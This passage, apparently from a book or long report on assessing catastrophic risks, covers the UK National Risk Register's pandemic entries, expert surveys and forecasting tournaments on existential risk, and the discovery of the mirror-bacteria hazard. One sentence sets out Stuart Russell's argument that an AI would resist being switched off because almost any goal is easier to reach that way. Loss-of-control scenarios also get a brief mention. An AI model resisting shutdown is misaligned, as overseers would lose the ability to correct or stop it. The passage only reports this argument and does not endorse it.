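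Officials also made opposite assumptions about the response: they estimated 820,000 deaths from influenza by assuming that no countermeasure worked, and 200 deaths from an emerging disease by assuming that contact tracing would stop the outbreak. These assumptions complicate the comparison with COVID-19, whose 235,000 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour, which is much closer to the influenza estimate than to the estimate for emerging diseases.

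The register arguably had the scale of a pandemic about right, since officials meant influenza to represent all pandemics. But their plans were specific to influenza. They assumed that the virus would spread whatever they did, and prepared to treat the sick and manage the dead. One case of influenza leads to the next in about three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts. The interval for COVID-19 was closer to five or six days, so tracing might have slowed it if Britain had been able to test and isolate people in large numbers. Nobody had planned for a new disease that was as widespread as influenza but called for the methods used against SARS.

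The rule for adding hazards helps explain why the gap lasted. The group looked for hazards with new consequences. Influenza and coronavirus pandemics both fill hospitals and keep people from work, so the group had little reason to list a coronavirus pandemic as well. It would have had a reason to do so if it had looked for hazards that need different remedies.

### What the reviews found

Hallett's inquiry identified five flaws in the assessments. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario and planned to cope with illness instead of preventing it. They paid too little attention to how one emergency can cause another, to people whom poverty or poor health makes vulnerable, and to what the country could do in response. The harm from lockdowns illustrates the neglect of knock-on effects. National output fell by 25 percent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and no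 one had assessed that risk beforehand. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture connections between risks well enough.

Between 2008 and 2019, editions of the assessment repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans belonging to individual health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. A correct entry would not have guaranteed a good plan. A severe influenza pandemic was at the top of the list, but in 2016 a large exercise called Cygnus showed that Britain was not ready for one.

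Several government witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond, who had run the unit that compiled the assessment, made a better defence. She argued that no government can plan for everything, that Britain relied on adapting its general capabilities, and that her unit lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. Resources are a real constraint, but one additional scenario, a coronavirus that spread like influenza, would have exposed the missing capacity for testing and tracing without requiring officials to imagine a new kind of hazard.

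The government had already asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for the first external review of the method. In September 2021 the academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk, studying how risks connect, and giving less weight to likelihood, which is often hard to assess with confidence. It wanted officials to set priorities by the possible impact and by how well prepared the country was. That advice suits hazards with no track record, but officials still need to consider likelihood, because they could not choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for an asteroid by impact alone.

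In December 2021 a House of Lords committee chaired by James Arbuthnot published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It criticised the secrecy of the assessment and its treatment of emergencies as separate events, and proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The government did not create the office, but it became more open. BBC News' *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that the 2023 register contained previously classified information. Hallett welcomed the broader disease scenarios in the 2022 assessment, but found no apparent reference to interconnected risks. In its reply to her, the government stated that it had strengthened the risk assessment with more external challenge, set up a single cabinet committee for resilience and begun a wider review.

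### The register since 2022

The most visible change is that the pandemic entry no longer names influenza. The 2022 scenario leaves the route of transmission open, and officials list a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. But they kept the severity of the influenza scenario. In the 2019 scenario, half the population fell ill and 2.5 percent of those people died, which gave 820,000 deaths. The 2022 scenario used the same percentages with a slightly larger population, which gave 840,000.

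The new version of the emerging disease entry describes a respiratory virus that kills a quarter of its patients and is contained at 2,000 cases by border measures, isolation and tracing. If containment failed, according to the entry, the result would come under the separate pandemic risk. But the pandemic scenario has a fatality rate only a tenth as high. If a virus with 25 percent fatality infected half the population, about 8.4 million people would die, far more than in any scenario in the assessment. Such a virus might well spread less, because people would try hard to avoid it, but the 2016 assessment noted that there was no known link between how easily influenza spreads and how severe it is.

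The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on July 14. It covers 95 risks, eight of them linked scenarios, compared with 89 in 2025, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). New entries include a cyber attack on the water supply, a failure of widely used digital systems, and interference in democracy. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", has the maximum impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent over five years.

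That likelihood is open to question. A month earlier, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the public health body for England, had put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25 percent over the same length of time in its own assessment, according to *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026). UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a method similar to the register's, so the difference probably comes from the scenarios or the historical data. In 2018, officials told the health secretary that the yearly chance was 3 percent because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century, which works out to 14 percent over five years. Counting the four pandemics since 1957 is also reasonable, and it gives nearly 6 percent a year, or about 26 percent over five years, which puts the same hazard in a different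 column of the grid.

Officials now separate acute risks, which are sudden events, from chronic ones, which do damage over many years. Climate change, resistance to antibiotics and artificial intelligence are chronic risks. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers these separately, and they do not appear on the grid. Those responsible for acute risks must also show how chronic risks affect their scenarios, for example how AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

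In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government confirmed that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk. That category suits slow changes such as warming, but it suits AI less well because some of the feared disasters would be sudden. The government added that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The government has therefore listed the hazard, but readers of the main register cannot compare it with a pandemic or a power failure.

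### What other countries include

Switzerland has one of the broadest national assessments. It covers pandemics, climate change, AI, solar storms, asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions. Swiss planners also describe each hazard at three levels of intensity (considerable, major and extreme), which is close to what the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended for Britain. The British register includes most of the same hazards but not asteroids. The Dutch, New Zealand and Canadian assessments include fewer, but all three cover pandemics and climate change. Canada's first National Risk Profile, from 2023, concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. The American assessment differs from the others because Congress asked for one on global catastrophes and named six hazards.

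Some of these differences arise because countries face different hazards, and others because they have different rules for what to include. The British threshold of 2019, for example, comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a century, and impacts by asteroids a kilometre across are five times too rare to meet it. Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics are all below that threshold, and those from nuclear war and climate change are right at it. Pandemics and eruptions still get onto a national list because milder forms are common enough, but the forms that might end a civilization are left out.

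### Whether a register is a forecast

Officials have long insisted that a reasonable worst case is a scenario for planning, not a prediction. The distinction is fair, because preparing for a worst case is not a mistake if the outcome is milder. In July 2009 the government's worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. In her 2010 review of the response, Deirdre Hine worried that people would mistake such figures for predictions, and recommended using them more carefully.

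The defence works for an event that turns out milder than the worst case, but not for one that turns out a thousand times worse. Planners use a worst case to decide how much to prepare for, so setting one implies that anything much larger is too unlikely to matter. Officials stated this explicitly in the 2016 entry, where they judged sustained spread of an emerging disease unlikely. Their rules also required a minimum probability, and they placed every hazard on a scale of likelihood, so the register contained forecasts even if the number of deaths was not one.

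A planning tool also has to lead to useful plans, and the emerging disease entry failed to do so, even judged without hindsight about the death toll. A planner who read it in 2019 would have prepared isolation beds for a few hundred patients and contact tracing for a few thousand people. Officials had low confidence in the entry and should therefore have prepared for a wider range of outcomes, but they did not.

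The way the register combines its two scores is also a problem for readers who use it as a catalogue of severity. The 2018 briefing paired the 3 percent yearly chance of any influenza pandemic with the 750,000 deaths of the worst one. That percentage is based on three pandemics, and only the one in 1918 was deadly on anything like that scale. Multiplying the two figures would therefore exaggerate the risk, as in the earlier example of nuclear war. But the grid also leaves out the risk from pandemics worse than its worst case.

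That missing part is the most important one for global catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) notes that COVID-19 falls short of most definitions of a global catastrophe, some of which require the loss of at least 10 percent of humanity. The register's pandemic would kill about 1.25 percent of the British population, while the virus with 25 percent fatality would kill 12.5 percent if it spread as widely.

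A Kaplan and Garrick curve, which plots likelihood against damage, would show both problems, and officials could draw one without exact probabilities. Even a rough curve for emerging diseases in 2019 would have had to include some chance of a coronavirus that spread like influenza. The 2026 guide still describes disease X with a single worst case, in which half the population falls ill, and adds that the true share could be higher or lower.

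## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The 2019 British entry for emerging diseases was reassuring but wrong. Other reassuring works on catastrophic risk could also be wrong, whether they review the evidence or report what experts or forecasters believe. But alarming works may be biased too, because people who worry about a catastrophe are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it.

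### Pinker's case against alarm

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses long-run data to show that people live longer, safer and richer lives than their ancestors. In its chapter on existential threats, the best-known optimistic overview of the subject, he argues that most warnings of doom are exaggerated. He reasons that people can imagine endless disasters, so a long list of them shows little about what will happen, and that most earlier prophecies of doom failed. He thinks people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which in humans is a product of evolution. He takes nuclear war more seriously, but points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that stockpiles are far below their Cold War peak. He also worries that people who expect the worst will stop trying to solve problems.

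In 2019 Émile Torres accused Pinker of quoting opponents out of context and attacking weak versions of their arguments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the point about domination in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a machine needs no desire for power because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off. Pinker's data on human welfare are not relevant to that dispute.

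The data are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that the largest wars are so far apart that seven decades without one do not show that the risk has changed. If wars that kill more than ten million people come once a century on average, the chance of 70 years without one is e^(−0.7), or about 50 percent. A peace that long would therefore not be surprising even if the risk had not fallen.

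In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that biological terror or error would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but Rees wins only if the virus came from a laboratory, and scientists still disagree about whether it did.

Pinker is right that vivid scenarios can make estimates too high, as the unpacking effect shows. His argument from failed prophecies is weaker, because nobody would be left to record a prophecy of extinction that came true.

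### Reviews limited to good evidence

A literature review can be reassuring because of its rules for what to include. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The panel left out any further acceleration in ice-sheet flow because published research gave no basis for a number. It disclosed this, but a reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the upper limit. In 2013, with better ice models, the panel projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century.

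Leaving a risk out of a total has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, and with existential risks this can change the total enormously. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, the hazards with a long physical record, make up less than a thousandth of Ord's total. Ord's estimate may well be far too high, but a review of only those three hazards could not show this, because it would exclude nearly all of the disputed risk.

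Reviewers have good reasons for such rules, since a review that repeated every speculation would be useless. But quoting the result as an estimate of the whole risk is misleading.

### Rankings that follow the news

Each January the World Economic Forum publishes a *Global Risks Report*. For years it included a poll in which several hundred business leaders, officials and academics scored a list of risks by likelihood and impact, and the rankings changed with the news.

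| Edition | Recent news | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Collapse of the American housing market | Falling asset prices first for both likelihood and impact |
| 2015 | Russian annexation of Crimea, Ebola in West Africa | War between states first for likelihood, infectious disease second for impact |
| 2016 | More than a million refugees and migrants reach Europe | Forced migration first for likelihood |
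| 2020 | Climate strikes, Australian bushfires | Environmental risks take the first five places for likelihood |
| 2021 | COVID-19 | Infectious disease first for impact |

In January 2020, as the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan, infectious disease was outside the survey's top five risks for both likelihood and impact. Nothing had happened since 2015 to make a pandemic much less likely or less harmful, but respondents had stopped hearing about Ebola.

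News can also be evidence. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was a sign of the much larger war it began in 2022, so respondents in 2015 were right to worry more about war. But they were scoring risks over ten years, and a good ten-year estimate should not change as quickly as these rankings did. The forum also changed the list of risks between editions, which accounts for some of the movement.

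### The Oxford conference survey

In July 2008, the organisers of a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
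| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Participants considered an AI disaster that killed a billion people about as likely as one that killed everyone, so they apparently expected a disaster of that size to cause extinction. They considered a natural pandemic a hundred times less likely to kill everyone than to kill a billion people. They also gave a 60 percent probability to a natural pandemic that killed a million people. COVID-19 passed a million deaths in 2020, so that event has happened if the virus was natural.

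Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, although some participants may have left a blank to mean zero chance. Participants also suggested risks that were missing from the form, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroids.

### Why medians need not add up

The eight listed causes add up to 17.6 percent, or 16.6 percent without the separate entry for nuclear wars, which "all wars" already includes. The overall estimate was 19 percent, so participants seem to have left only 2.4 percentage points for everything not on the form.

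But that subtraction is not valid, because the sum of the medians can differ from the median total. Suppose three people each give 9 percent to a different hazard and zero to the other two. The median for every hazard is zero, so the medians sum to zero, but each person's total is 9 percent, so the median total is 9 percent. The error can also go the other way. Suppose two hazards cannot both happen, and three people give them 10 and 0 percent, 0 and 10 percent, and 10 and 10 percent. Each hazard has a median of 10 percent, so the medians sum to 20 percent, but the three people's totals are 10, 10 and 20 percent, so the median total is 10 percent.

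The Oxford participants could therefore have assigned much more than 2.4 percentage points to unlisted hazards, or none. To find out, the organisers would have had to subtract each person's listed risks from that person's total and take the median of the differences. Adding up the medians in a published table of risks is the same mistake, because the sum of the medians need not equal the median of the totals.

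### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting contests normally reward people whose predictions come true, but nobody would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because the answers arrive slowly and few near-term events can be used to judge who is right about distant ones.

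The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, tried a different design from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in forecasting contests. Participants gave estimates, explained them, argued in teams and could then revise them. The institute tested bonus payments for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

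The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and all figures are medians for the period up to 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
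| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

Experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and they also thought it more likely to end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, 30 percent for the experts and 11 percent for the superforecasters. More than half of the sixfold gap between their extinction estimates therefore comes from disagreement about severity.

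The institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The gaps were 2.6 and 0.5 percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates was nearly the same for both risks. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from a general attitude to extreme risks rather than from the experts' knowledge of AI.

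Superforecasters and Ord also ranked the hazards differently. The superforecasters judged extinction about seven times as likely from nuclear war as from an engineered pathogen. Ord estimated that engineered pathogens were more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

### Why debate changed few minds

After four months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed about as much as before. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' theorem. It would be less puzzling, they say, if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future,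 and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Even people who apply Bayes' theorem perfectly can keep disagreeing. Suppose one person puts the probability of human extinction at 6 percent and another at 1 percent, and both learn of an event that is ten times as likely if humanity is heading for extinction as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to 39 percent and 9 percent. Shared evidence leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged, so people with different starting points need a great deal of it before their estimates are close. In theory, each should also treat the other's opinion as evidence, but participants in the tournament hardly did so.

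Participants had little shared evidence to work with. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that those most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 questions about the nearer future. They disagreed about whether to reason from the details of the technology or from how rarely anything like extinction has happened, and no event before 2030 was likely to settle that.

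Practical problems also hindered the debate. Participants recalled that replies to their comments could take a week or more, that they knew most team-mates only by anonymous user names, and that one forecast could take 90 minutes. One participant doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects at all. A debate in this format may show only that people rarely change their minds through slow correspondence with strangers.

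### One in 15 million

The answer format made more difference than expertise did. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, between the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first gave people ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer for extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than in the first survey. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

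Both answers are hard to believe. One in 15 million for all causes together is a fifteenth of Ord's estimate for asteroids alone. Most people have probably never formed an opinion about such a number, so they base their answer on how the question is asked. A request for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99, and a list that includes lightning and future presidents suggests a tiny one.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. One commenter proposed separating their effects by giving rare examples as percentages and common ones as odds. An employee of the institute expected superforecasters and experts to be less easily swayed, because they had more practice with probability or had thought about the subject before. That is plausible, but even a small part of the effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 100, their 3 percent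 estimate for AI would become about 1 in 3,300.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series of polls on existential risk from AI. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and used 1,580 after excluding those from people invited by mistake.

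For one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Because people choose round numbers, the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when the share of respondents at or above the higher answer grows from just under half to just over half. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 put the risk at roughly 10 percent or more, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51 percent across all three wordings.

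Wording also affected the dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two similar questions therefore produced dates 56 years apart in the same year, whereas the answer to the first question had moved only 19 years, from 2061, in the eight years since the 2016 survey.

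The share of worried researchers also depends on the question. In 2024, 43 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI causing a catastrophe, compared with 83 percent for false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still be more concerned about deepfakes, which already exist. But a journalist could leave readers with quite different impressions by citing 3, 43 or 51 percent as the share of researchers who fear an AI catastrophe.

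### Who answers

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. If none of them would have put the risk at 10 percent or more, the true share is about 5 percent instead of 51. If all of them would have, it is about 95 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate bias also matters. Suppose worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, and let x be their true share. Then

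2x / (2x + 1 − x) = 0.51

and x is about 34 percent. If they were three times as likely to respond, x is about 26 percent.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think that bias from who chose to respond was small in the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very intelligent machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or not at all gave the same median estimate of 5 percent.

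The last point is strong evidence that activists did not produce the result. But it also means that a typical estimate came from someone who had barely considered the question, and such people are the most likely to be influenced by the format.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded less often and were more worried, which could lower the figures. The 2024 paper also suggests that the survey reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Nobody knows whether their underrepresentation raises or lowers the average.

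Other polls do much less to avoid selection bias. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 percent before the event began, three times the researchers' average on a similar question. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a survey of 44 people, including staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its results were about the fourth highest when compared with some 15 earlier estimates. In 2026 the organisation Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom put extinction at about 50 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the makers found interviewees through their own contacts and admit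 that safety staff are overrepresented. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and that the three highest answers, 60 to 80 percent, all came from mathematics professors at one university.

The tournament had the same problem in a milder form. About 42 percent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

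Selection affects expert surveys even before anyone is invited. Scientists who think a hazard is negligible seldom spend a career on it, so the experts on that hazard are mostly people who take it seriously. Choosing more carefully which experts to invite cannot correct this. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions about the next year or two, where the safest prediction is usually that nothing dramatic will happen. The habit of expecting little change helps them in tournaments but could mislead them about a new technology.

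### Median, mean and geometric mean

Even with perfect sampling, someone has to combine the answers into a single estimate. Suppose five respondents answer the question about AI with 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent.

- The median is the middle answer, 5 percent.
- The mean is the sum divided by five, 16.2 percent.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, 3.2 percent.

The 2023 results had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The two are easy to confuse, and IFLScience reported the median as a mean.

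The averages respond differently to extreme answers. If the most worried person says 99 percent instead of 65, the mean rises to 23 percent and the median stays at 5. If the least worried person says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 3.2 to 0.8 percent. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Rasmussen's team used the geometric mean in its control rod estimate.

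The choice of average matters because estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists public figures whose estimates range from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. The mean is the correct summary for someone who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right, because the chance of catastrophe is then the average of their five probabilities. The median is better for someone who suspects that the extreme answers are careless or insincere. The geometric mean suits someone who wants a tenfold error in either direction to count equally. A pollster who publishes only one average has therefore made a judgement about the respondents, and readers need the full distribution of answers to make their own.

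How a question defines the event needs as much care as the average answer. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in June 2026, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates sound far more alarming than the tournament's, but according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars (which a single hurricane can exceed), or very serious damage to democracy or privacy.

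### Checking the forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

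| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public.

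However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule also gives extinction a probability of zero, a forecast that can never be scored as wrong because extinction would leave no one to score it.

The institute now questions a regular panel of experts about AI. According to Portfolio, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10 percent. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.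 Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, says that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the chance is disturbingly high.

The tournament's underestimates of AI progress are a reason to distrust the dates that forecasters give for powerful AI. They are a weaker reason to distrust forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, because the institute found almost no correlation between those estimates and participants' accuracy on the 38 questions.

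The reason may be that the risk is again a product, the chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2100 multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. Test results are evidence mainly about the first factor. If the superforecasters had given such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving, then became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate for extinction from AI would double from 0.38 to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the experts' 3 percent. Timing alone could explain the whole gap only if they had given powerful AI about a one-in-eight chance or less of arriving this century.

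Faster progress could also affect the second factor, since it leaves less time to make the systems safe. A superforecaster who had counted on several decades of preparation should raise their estimate by more than the simple product implies. The 38 results do not test this argument, which depends on how well people will use the time. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

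## Mirror bacteria, a hazard added to the lists in 2024

Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect opinions about hazards that somebody has already named. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a hazard that hardly anyone had studied. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) expected building one to take at least a decade and argued against attempting it.

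### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right gloves, have the same parts but cannot be rotated to match. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use only one of the two forms. Their DNA has right-handed building blocks, and their proteins have left-handed ones. Glycine is the only one of the 20 standard protein building blocks without handedness. Nobody knows why life follows this pattern.

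Handedness matters because molecules in living things work by fitting together. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026). Chemists already make mirror proteins, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. These molecules cannot reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues want research on them to continue.

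In a mirror bacterium, every molecule with a handedness would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules at once. On its own, such a cell would work exactly like the ordinary bacterium it copied. The danger is that, in contact with other life, it might escape both immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by fitting onto handed molecules on their surface, and the viruses also depend on a fit.

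The chemist Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group behind the warning, explained the focus on bacteria to Marshall (2025) in *The story of mirror life*. A mirror virus would be harmless because it could reproduce only inside a mirror cell, and mirror plants and animals would be far harder to build.

### From a letter in 1992 to a warning in 2024

Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. That year, chemists at Purdue University warned in a letter to *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in Smith 2025, *Opening remarks*). They told anyone hoping to build life to consider the matter in detail before starting. In 2010 a *Wired* article noted that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit its numbers. Neither the letter nor the article led to a thorough study.

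In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia for four days to choose bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. One of their favourites was to make mirror bacteria, which might produce new drugs and reveal something about the origin of life. John Glass, a biologist who was there, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that everybody "thought this was cool". That year the foundation awarded three million dollars to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

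Meanwhile the American funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) was looking for catastrophic biological risks. A staff member suggested mirror life, and in 2019 the funder began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study this and other threats. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted found one.

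By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, and Glass, who said he felt ill as he saw where 20 years of his work might lead. They could not disprove the claim, and published a 299-page technical report along with the article in *Science*.

### Why it took 32 years

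For much of that time the danger seemed too remote to study. Relman told Ornes that it had been an almost purely theoretical question 20 years earlier. Chemists who made mirror molecules didn't know how far biologists had come in building cells from scratch, and the biologists didn't know how large the mirror molecules had become, so few people noticed that the two lines of work could be combined. Glass recalls that nobody at the 2019 workshop was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease.

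Expertise alone might not have been enough, because most experts' first reaction was reassuring. Szostak at first thought that a mirror bacterium could not cause disease, since disease-causing bacteria have highly evolved mechanisms for attacking their hosts. The immunologist Timothy Hand thought that the body can make antibodies against any shape, mirrored or not. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells must detect an invader using receptors that are themselves handed.

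As with nuclear winter, the discovery required combining fields that specialists had kept apart. But Crutzen and Birks came across the smoke while working on ozone, whereas Open Philanthropy was paying people to look for new hazards. Dickens expected research to be less useful for predicting hazards that depend on future technology, as mirror bacteria do. A deliberate search still found them at least a decade early, although it had the advantage that the basic idea was already in print.

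The idea that mirror bacteria could be dangerous was in print before John Leslie's 1996 book, the earliest of the six scholarly catalogues compared above. Neither Leslie nor the later compilers up to 2020 gave mirror bacteria a separate entry, and a 2026 Lancet Commission list reportedly omits them too. Before 2024, the compilers had little evidence to use. A passing remark in a letter was no reason to rank one imagined organism above hundreds of others, and nobody had yet worked out how a microbe with no special adaptations for infection could kill.

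### Whether "engineered pandemics" covered it

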